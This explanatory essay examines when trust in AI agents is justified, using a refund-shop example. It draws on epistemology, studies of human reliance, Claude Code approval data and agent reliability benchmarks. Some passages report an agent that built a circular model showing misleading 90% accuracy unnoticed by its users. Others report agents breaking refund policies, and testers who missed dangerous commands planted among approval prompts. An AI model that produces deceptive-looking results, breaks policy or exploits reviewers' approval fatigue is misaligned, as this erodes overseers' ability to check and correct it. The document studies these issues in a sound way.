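Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time*, argues that computational reliabilism risks being circular when applied to AI. If a reliable system is one that tends to give trustworthy predictions, we need to explain what makes a prediction trustworthy without saying that it comes from a reliable system. A shop that uses an AI to issue refunds can avoid this problem by defining a correct refund in terms that don't depend on the AI's reliability.

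Ferrario also replaces belief, which someone either has or lacks, with *credence*, a degree of confidence. A credence is *vindicated* when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, which developers can measure during design. Following W. H. Tang's theory of justified credence, Ferrario proposes that a credence in a system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if it results from an assessment process that tends to produce a high proportion of vindicated credences. Ferrario's *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) takes the same approach.

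Suppose ten shops each try a different agent, with true success rates ranging from 80% to 99%. If all ten managers watch demonstrations like Ruth's, they may all become 98% confident, and perhaps two of them will be about right. If they all order audits like Colin's, perhaps nine will estimate the true rate to within three points, depending on the sample size. Ruth is one of the two lucky managers. She used the same unreliable method as the other eight, so her confidence is accurate but not justified.

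On this account, confidence in an agent can be justified even if the agent is poor, because a careful audit would leave the manager with justified low confidence in it. Checking whether the audit itself is reliable is harder because, according to Ferrario, a system's actual trustworthiness is generally unknown once it is in use. A shop could test an auditor on old cases whose mistakes it has already found, but those may be the easiest mistakes to find.

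Two people who have seen the same test results may also reasonably differ about a single output. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust*, imagine a wolf-recognition program that has done well in testing but labels a picture of a Siberian husky as a wolf. Someone who knows little about dogs accepts the answer. A dog trainer rejects it because she knows something about this picture that the program's success rate leaves out. She still thinks the program is reliable overall, since one mistake hardly changes that rate.

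### Which success rate counts?

Colin's 98% leaves something out as well. The agent does much better on ordinary requests than on disputed ones, in which the customer and the shop's records disagree. Disputed requests make up 3% of the total. Over 10,000 requests, the results would be:

| Kind of request | Number | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,700 | 9,593 | 107 | 98.9% |
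| Disputed | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,803 | 197 | 98% |

Nearly half of the mistakes come from 3% of the requests. Suppose a customer writes that her parcel never arrived, although the courier's records show a delivery, and the agent approves a refund. Colin could be 98% confident in this decision if he counts it among all refund decisions, or 70% if he counts it among disputed ones.

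Someone assessing the agent could also keep dividing its requests into narrower kinds. The agent might get 85% of disputed parcel claims right, but only 60% of those from blocks of flats. If the assessor adds the day of the week, the value of the parcel and the customer's surname, the resulting kind of request will have occurred only once, and the agent's success rate on it will be either 100% or 0%. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979 and did not claim to have solved it.

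Reliabilism faces what became known as the *generality problem*. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman named Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced her belief can be classed as vision, as identifying a tree, as judging by the shape of a leaf, or as looking through a solid obstruction, the window. These types of process differ greatly in reliability. Until reliabilists specify which type counts, we cannot tell from their theory whether Smith's belief is justified.

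Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general rule, since anyone who knows the verdict they want can pick a kind of process to suit each case. It must give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. And it must explain those verdicts by reliability. Dividing beliefs by whether they are based on adequate evidence could give sensible verdicts, but it would fail the third condition because it explains justification by evidence.

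Conee and Feldman find no rule that meets all three requirements. Everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance, for example, can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Very narrow categories fail too. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who counts the notches on an elm leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. Only elm leaves look exactly like that, so his process is perfectly reliable under its narrowest description, even though it relies on a magic number.

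Another proposal, by James Beebe, uses statistics to find the right kind. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this proposal either gives no definite answer or makes every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable. In the shop, the second result would mean dividing the requests until each kind contained only successes or only failures, and Ruth's luck would then look the same as Colin's good judgement.

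In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) suggests measuring reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one and over cases that led to the same sort of belief. He cites a 2019 experiment on an image program that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Such a program is unreliable when measured over everything someone could show it, yet people seem to get justified beliefs from it when the pictures are ordinary.

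This rules out 98% for the customer with the missing parcel, and it may rule out 70% too. Suppose the agent approves 150 of the 300 disputed requests and refuses the other 150, and it is right about 135 of the refusals but only 75 of the approvals. Colin is looking at an approval, so the relevant rate is 50%. He still has to decide which requests are similar enough to count, and Buijsman's proposal leaves room for disagreement about that.

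Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, so it gives Colin no reason to prefer a different one. Even someone who rejects reliabilism and asks only for good reasons must explain why one of the many applicable success rates is a good reason to believe this particular output.

Colin can make progress without a general solution because he knows what he is deciding. If he wants to know how many wrong payments to expect next month, 98% is the right figure, as long as disputed requests remain at 3% of the total. If they rose to 20%, perhaps because customers had learned that disputing works, the overall rate would fall to about 93% even though the agent had not changed. If he wants to know whether to let one disputed payment through unchecked, he needs the rate for disputed approvals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*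 makes a similar distinction between *global* reliability, which is success across all or many uses of a process, and *local* reliability, which is success in situations linked to the one at hand.

### Who uses the system and what is at stake

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that computational reliabilists leave out the person who reads the output. They discuss a rescue robot that helps police and other emergency workers explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could think a contaminated laboratory is safe. The robot's output is the same for everyone,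 but only some users form reliable beliefs from it.

Schmidt and Blatt accept that assessing a system alone may make sense when it is fully automated. But even if no clerk reads the agent's decisions, a manager still reads its monthly figures and decides whether to leave it running. A manager who assumes that 98% applies to every kind of request is like the novice looking at the robot's screen.

They also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. In a familiar example, someone sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, since the bank is usually open then. If finding it closed would mean missing a deadline and paying a small fine, we would probably say that this person knows the bank will be open. If missing the deadline would be disastrous, we would expect them to check the opening hours first, even though their evidence is the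 same.

Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge *pragmatic encroachment*, and some deny that it occurs. They can say the person is equally justified in both cases and the stakes change only what it is sensible to do. On either view, the auditor's report may be enough for $20 refunds but not for a payment that could bankrupt a supplier.

Most users cannot assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess both how well the machine works and how well its users are trained.

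### Competence and alignment

An agent may be good at its job while the company behind it has aims that differ from the user's. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, argue that justified trust in an AI assistant requires competence and alignment. Competence is the ability to do the task well. Alignment, as they use the word, means having interests, values and incentives that fit the user's. They apply both conditions to the developer as well as the assistant, because users depend on both.

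Suppose the supplier of the refund agent starts charging the shop a fee for each payment the agent sends. The agent's record is still excellent, but the supplier now has a reason to make the next version a little more generous, so Colin has grounds to doubt that the record will last.

A reliabilist might reply that Colin needs to watch only the success rate, because incentives matter only if they affect it. This is largely right for one version of an agent doing the same work under the same conditions. But the record covers the past, and a change in incentives is evidence about what may happen next. Incentives also matter when good work is hard to tell from bad, as when an assistant recommends a product and the assistant's developer earns a commission from the seller.

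Manzini and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee them. They distinguish trust that fits the evidence from trust in an assistant that really is trustworthy. The second is what ultimately matters, but users have only the evidence to go on. They use "justified" to mean that trusting the assistant is reasonable, not required, so someone could accept all the evidence and still prefer to pay a clerk.

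### Does anyone need to understand why it works?

Some people would say that Colin lacks something even with a perfect audit, because he doesn't know why the agent decides as it does. Durán describes their position as a demand for *transparency*, meaning that a person is justified in believing an output only if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reason to accept that account. He gives the example of BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. A diagram of the connections it had used showed that the drug acts on a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Researchers could compare this explanation with what they knew of biology, which they could not have done with a success rate alone.

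Reliabilists reply that no person could follow every step of a large program, so a strict demand for transparency would rule out much of modern science. Durán adds that the steps that produced an output cannot justify trusting it. Wu and Zhang could have traced everything their network did with a photograph without learning whether criminals can be identified by their faces. Durán compares algorithms to microscopes, which we trust because of the laws of optics used to build them, the observer's knowledge and the judgement of other scientists. But the comparison also supports those who demand transparency, since somebody does understand the optics.

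Schmidt and Blatt take a middle position. They think people can sometimes rely on an opaque system, but that certifiers need what they call a *construction model*, which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee, and what they have done about them. It is hard to know what sort of errors to expect without some knowledge of how a system works.

Such knowledge also helps with the generality problem, because it can show which cases are alike. In a well-known experiment, a program that told huskies from wolves turned out to rely on the snow in the background. Its success with wolves in the snow is therefore no reason to trust it on a husky in the snow. Likewise, if Colin discovered that his agent settles disputed claims largely by whether the customer has attached a photograph, he would know to count claims with and without photographs separately, and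 to expect trouble once customers learn to attach one every time.

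## Does people's confidence follow how reliable the system is?

Colin had an audit to guide him, but most people who work with an AI agent have only their own experience of it. Studies from 2026 show that people's confidence does respond to an agent's successes and failures, but slowly, and that what they say about their confidence often differs from how they behave. So the refund shop can't just rely on its clerks to check the agent closely while it is making mistakes and relax as it improves.

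### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can measure confidence with a questionnaire, for example by having clerks rate the statement "I can rely on the system" from 1 to 5. They can also observe behaviour, such as how often a clerk accepts the agent's drafts or lets it decide alone.

The two methods often give different results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice. A rating sums up a whole experience, but people accept or reject advice case by case. Someone may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with them, even if both are often wrong.

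Behaviour can also be misleading. A clerk who accepts 95% of the agent's drafts may be careless, or the drafts may be excellent. To tell which, researchers need to know the right answers and what the clerk would have decided without help.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Many experiments therefore have people decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. Schemmer and colleagues, whose 2023 definition about half of the reviewed experiments use, call reliance *appropriate* when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They measure it with two rates:

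- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong alone and the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their own answer when they were right alone and the AI is wrong.

Suppose two clerks, Priya and Tom, each judge the same 100 refund claims. Working alone, both get the same 70 right, and an AI agent gets 80 right. Priya then weighs the agent's advice against her own view, while Tom always follows it.

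| Clerk alone | Agent's advice | Claims | Priya's final decision is right | Tom's final decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 78 | 80 |

Priya's relative AI reliance is 11 out of 22, or 50%, and her relative self-reliance is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Tom scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. He gets more claims right than she does, because the agent is better than either clerk and she rejects much of its good advice.

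Tom's method works only while the agent stays accurate. Suppose a new refund policy cuts the agent's accuracy to 60%, so that it is wrong on 25 of the 70 claims the clerks get right on their own and right on 15 of the 30 they get wrong. Tom's accuracy also falls to 60%. If Priya switches to the agent's answer and keeps her own at the same rates as before, she still gets about 71 of the 100 claims right.

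An older scoring method counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that measure, Priya over-relied on 11 of the agent's 20 wrong recommendations. In eight of those cases she had already made the same mistake on her own, so the advice misled her only three times.

Raees and Papangelis found that interfaces that made people think harder before accepting advice tended to improve reliance, while displaying the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. But 20 of the 22 experiments used participants without relevant expertise, and seven only simulated the AI. The scores also can be calculated only when a person makes the final decision. Once the shop lets the agent send small refunds alone, no clerk gives a first answer to compare with the agent's.

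### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists were studying Tom's habit long before language models existed. They call it *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends instead of checking for oneself. Complacent monitoring is closely related. The crew of the Royal Majesty, for example, did not notice that their navigation system had malfunctioned.

Later experiments found the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake became less willing to use it, even when it still did better than a human. In other experiments, people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues think the kind of task explains much of this conflict, since people rely less on algorithms for questions they consider subjective (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). A clerk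 might trust the agent on whether a parcel was lost but not on whether a jacket is badly made.

### How people update after a success or a failure

Biswas and colleagues tracked how people's confidence in an AI changed from one answer to the next. They recruited 240 American adults to use what looked like a single AI assistant for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten problems, and for each problem participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

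Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, determines how much each result should change a person's estimate. Suppose Priya thinks the agent has a 60% chance of being right, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen nine cases. If the agent then makes a mistake, her estimate should fall by a tenth, to 54%. The participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have, which would leave Priya at 57%.

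The researchers asked participants beforehand what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one, and used the replies to work out how firmly they held their first estimates. The participants then changed their estimates only about half as much as their own predictions implied. If people behave this way at work, their confidence will lag both when a supplier replaces a good model with a worse one and when an agent improves.

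This is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, in which people react too strongly to a system's mistakes. One possible reason is that participants saw every success as clearly as every failure. In a shop, by contrast, staff hear about a wrongly refused refund when the customer complains, but they rarely hear about the correct refunds.

Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. People whose estimate at the end of a task was ten points higher started the next task with an estimate about three points higher. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the AI's accuracy on the earlier task, its actual accuracy on that task made no further difference. Biswas and colleagues treat all such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since participants didn't know how the accuracy figures had been set, and a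 system's performance at one job can be weak evidence about how well its makers built it.

People's confidence in the AI came partly from their general trust in automation. Before seeing any of the AI's answers, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of this trust expected its accuracy to be about eight points higher. People who thought the AI was more accurate also handed it more decisions.

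### Confidence in different tasks

People seem better at adjusting their confidence to a task's consequences than to the agent's accuracy. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. They trusted it least, at 3.10 out of 5, when it drafted and sent an email to a professor, and they most wanted it to ask permission before doing so. Checking the materials for a graded assignment had higher stakes but did not cause the same drop in trust, apparently because students could verify the result.

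Some students were unhappy even when they rated the work a success, because the agent had acted without showing them what it was about to do. The researchers call this *delegation regret*. It has more to do with authority than with reliability, since an agent can send a perfect email that its user never meant to send. The students were few and new to such agents, but they did distinguish between actions. This was easier than learning an AI's accuracy, as other participants had to, because anyone can tell in advance that an email cannot be recalled.

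Wheeler and colleagues found similar distinctions in a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 jobs, one from each area of life. Average trust was 3.02 out of 5 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI together. On a scale from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (it does all of it), people wanted the most automation for travel, at 2.40, and the least for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51.

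People who trusted the agent one point more wanted about half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for the same task also wanted slightly more. Privacy worries made no difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. Their respondents' comments give this only moderate support. About a quarter asked both for help and for the agent to do the job itself, and 9% explicitly reserved the right to review or approve. More importantly for the question of reliability, no agent did any work in this study. Respondents said what they would like to delegate, but they may behave differently when a real agent offers to finish the job.

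### Confident people and weak results

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, compared what people said with their actions and the quality of their results. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes and an AI agent to complete a data-science exercise from a real hiring process. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left.

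When the researchers gave the agent the whole task at once, it used certain facts about each employee to invent a measure of who was likely to leave, then built a model that predicted that measure from the same facts. The model appeared to be more than 90% accurate but predicted nothing about real departures. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had models with this mistake, and none of the 11 noticed it.

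Participants who began with more trust in AI and more comfort in delegating to it ended up more confident in their work. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But graders did not rate their work as more complete or more valid.

Ma and colleagues also asked participants how much they involve themselves when they work with AI, then rated their actual involvement on the same five-level scale. The 12 novices in data science overstated their involvement by about one level on average, and none understated it. The eight experts' answers were close to their ratings. Almost nobody changed their answer after the session. The comparison is imperfect because participants described their usual work but were rated on an unfamiliar exercise. It still suggests that a manager should not rely on asking inexperienced clerks how carefully they check.

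Experts were not always careful either. One experienced data scientist gave the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing their work. The study had only 20 participants, so it is better for finding such patterns than for estimating how common they are.

### What programmers let an agent do

Experiments last an hour or two, while people who use an agent at work have months to learn what it can do. The longest large-scale record of such use comes from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that users with around 750 sessions choose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, and that experienced users also interrupt the agent nearly twice as often. These figures could mean that people learn when to step in, that the people who keep using the product were different from the start, or that users grow complacent.

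Anthropic favours the explanation that users learn to step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step beforehand. Data from its own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the product and its models were also improving, so staff may have needed to intervene less whether or not they had learned anything.

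The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that in 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in some others they already had all the help they needed. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* viewed the figures less generously, saying that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

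Selection must explain part of the pattern. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. The default setting also matters, because Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless users changed it, and some new users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but not yet switched it on.

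Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares users with different levels of expertise across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Between 28% and 33% of sessions by users of intermediate skill or better ended in confirmed success, such as code passing its tests, compared with 15% for novices. "Expert" here means knowing the subject of the task, which people may have learned years before using Claude Code. Another AI model judged each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

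The best evidence for complacency comes from approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than they read repeated requests.

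To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands placed early in a session and about 5% of those placed after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But the researchers knew which command was dangerous, which usage records could not have shown them, and the failure rate is too high for the setting to explain entirely.

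Learning, selection and complacency probably all contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from the February figures how much each did. People who had used the agent longer gave it more autonomy, but nobody compared the permissions each user gave with how often the agent was wrong on that user's tasks. People may even supervise less where mistakes are more likely. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

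The figures also predate 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier blocks risky actions and allows the rest. Most of these users therefore no longer have to choose automatic approval, so its use is weaker evidence of their confidence.

A refund shop could learn more from a small version of the testers' experiment. Each week, the manager could put a few drafts known to be wrong into each clerk's queue and count how many the clerks catch. That would measure how well the clerks check drafts, regardless of how much they say they trust the agent.

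### When one agent checks another

AI agents increasingly work in teams, so an agent may also have to decide whether to check another agent's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this by how much an agent gives up to check. Chen uses "trust" only to mean that an agent does less of this checking after its partner has built up a good record, and makes no claim about what the models believe.

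Four agents play a series of games in which they must assemble a four-part password to escape. Each can solve one part. An agent can spend a coin to check another part or submit a password, which eliminates it from the game if any part is wrong. If nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script, so Chen can decide when it gives wrong answers.

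Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. When the scripted partner was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60–85% less with memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks per game instead of 4.9, and GPT-5.1 made 0.4 instead of 2.8. Memory made much less difference for two smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini made 1.2 checks instead of 1.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.7 instead of 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

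These counts include checks on every teammate. Even without memory of earlier games, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on the scripted partner, so most of its reduction came from checking copies of itself less often. The result therefore shows that models check less within a team that has done well, but it is weaker evidence that they track one partner's record.

When the scripted partner made a mistake in the first game and none afterwards, GPT-5.1 still checked 1.2 times per game, about three times as often as with a faultless partner. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the partner that had failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept spreading theirs across the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

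The models' checking depended on when failures happened as well as how many there were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted partner after the partner gave wrong answers in two consecutive games, but only 24% when the two wrong answers came four games apart. Chen suggests that the models carry forward a condensed account of past games, in which two failures look like a pattern if they are consecutive but not if they are scattered. Reacting more strongly to clustered errors is sometimes sensible, since a cluster may mean that something has broken, but a partner that fails regularly at wide intervals could escape notice.

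Models that checked less also scored better. GPT-5.1 won the most coins in every version of the game and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, and 99% of Gemini's eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password. This result depends heavily on the rules, which penalize hesitation at least as harshly as error. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and Chen ran only five series per model with a faultless partner. In a refund shop, where two agents that cannot agree could pass the claim to a clerk, an extra check would take a few seconds and leaving a case undecided would do little more harm.

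## How is the reliability of an AI agent measured?

Clerks judge an agent by the cases they happen to see. Developers test agents more methodically, usually on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a way to mark the results, and report the share of tasks the agent completes. That average doesn't measure reliability, because it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same request right tomorrow, and a misspelt name and a $4,000 overpayment each count as one failure.

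*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller set of twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions of reliability. The Princeton researchers derived the dimensions from the way engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, where a good average has never been enough. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time, and its target is at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

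| Dimension | What it concerns | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Success or failure, the kinds of action it takes, their order, and the cost |
| Robustness | Whether it copes when conditions change | Success after tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail | How well that confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score combining the two |
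| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | The share of tasks without a violation, and the severity of the violations |

Rabanser and colleagues treat all four as separate from capability, so a very capable agent can be unreliable, and a weak one can be highly reliable at the few things it can do.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

Suppose the shop tests two agents on the same 100 refund requests and runs every request five times. The steady agent gets 80 of the requests right on all five runs and the other 20 wrong on all five. The erratic agent gets every request right on four runs and wrong on one. Each agent is right 400 times out of 500, so both average 80%.

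The Princeton measure of *outcome consistency* separates them. For each task, the researchers calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and then average the results over all tasks. The formula comes from variance, a standard measure of spread. For an outcome that is either a success or a failure, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

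For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.8 on every request, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. For the steady agent, *p* is 1 on 80 requests and 0 on 20. The formula gives 1 for both values, so the agent's consistency is 1. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so consistency only makes sense alongside the success rate.

The difference grows when an agent repeats its work. If the erratic agent has an 80% chance of being right on each new try, whatever happened on the others, four tries at the same request would turn out like this:

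| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Requests it gets right at least once in four tries | 80% | 99.8% |
| Requests it gets right on all four tries | 80% | 41% |

The third row is useful to a developer who wants to know what an agent can do, and the erratic agent does much better there. The fourth row matters more to a shop that is about to let the agent pay customers.

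The steady agent is easier to give authority to because the shop can find out where it fails and send those requests to a clerk, as it could with the agent that made all its mistakes on damage claims. The shop can't do this with the erratic agent, since any request may be the one it gets wrong. The erratic agent would also treat customers unequally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies the same refund on two, and they point to the reputational damage and legal risk for the airline. Dishonest customers could also keep trying. If the agent wrongly pays a false claim one time in five, someone who submits the claim four times has a 59% chance of being paid at least once.

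All this depends on recognising the bad requests beforehand. If the steady agent's 20 failures share nothing a clerk could spot, the shop knows only that one request in five will go wrong. The erratic agent's errors are then easier to correct, because the shop can run each request five times before any money moves and take the majority answer. If the errors on each run are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and a split vote is a reason to call a clerk. The steady agent would make the same mistake on all five runs, so the vote would give no warning.

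Five runs also give only a rough estimate of an agent's consistency. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and it will score 0.2 on average. Scores from so few runs therefore tend to overstate consistency.

### What the Princeton researchers found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

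The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench is closer to the refund shop. In its airline tasks, the agent talks with simulated customers and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. The researchers kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found faults in the other 24, such as errors in the answer key.

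Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero. Some variation remained, partly because servers that handle many requests at once do not always round numbers in the same way. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. Another language model read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

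Consistency was low in every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action but take them in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare cases. Their use of computation also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

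To measure robustness, the researchers divided an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its rate under normal ones, and capped the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 72% when tools fail would score 0.8. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions without changing the task lowered scores more, though the size of the effect differed widely between models and the newest ones did somewhat better. Robustness to rewording is probably the most important kind for a shop, since customers describe the same problem, such as a missing parcel, in different words.

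The safety results were more encouraging. On τ-bench, the researchers checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of a policy. Recent models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is a particular concern for a shop whose agent issues refunds.

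The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Suppose a refund agent commits eight minor violations and two serious ones in 100 tasks. The average severity is 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.96. Another agent that commits four violations in 100 tasks, all serious, also scores 0.96. A shop would want to see frequency and severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report both. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

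That overall score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. It rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, even though success rates on the tasks rose considerably. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, and no company's models stood clearly apart from the rest.

The finding is easy to overstate because the overall score leaves out safety, which improved, and two of its three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models. The measures also deliberately exclude how often an agent succeeds. If the steady agent improved from 80% to 90%, its consistency would stay at 1, even though the shop would make half as many mistakes. The result therefore means that agents' success rates have improved much faster than anyone's ability to count on them to behave the same way next time, not that agents from 2026 fail as often as agents from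 2024.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep moving them on to harder ones. The researchers also accept that consistency is not always desirable. People who use an AI to brainstorm, for example, would rather not get the same ten ideas every time. Refund decisions should be more consistent, but even two honest clerks might disagree about a worn jacket, and some of an agent's inconsistency may come from a policy that does not settle the case.

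The study has several limits, most of which its own text acknowledges:

- Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do.
- The researchers used one *scaffold* per benchmark, meaning the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one could change the results.
- A language model judged the safety violations, and it makes mistakes of its own.
- The choice of measures, and the equal weight each dimension gets in the overall score, are matters of judgement.
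- With temperature at zero, the agents may have looked more consistent than they would in ordinary use.

The tests did not include deliberate attacks either, so a good robustness score is no evidence that the agent would refuse if a message ordered it to refund $1,000 to the sender.

Faulty benchmarks distort some measures more than others. Putting the 24 flawed airline tasks back made the agents look less accurate, and made most of them look less safe and worse at judging their own chances of success. Their consistency and robustness did not change in any regular way. One likely reason is that an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is marked wrong all five times if the answer key is wrong, so it still counts as consistent.

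### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An agent that fails a GAIA task may lack the ability to do it at all. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tried to rule out that explanation with a benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, so that a model cannot do well by getting one variant right and another wrong. The researchers introduced the benchmark in November 2026 and made about a fifth of the questions public.

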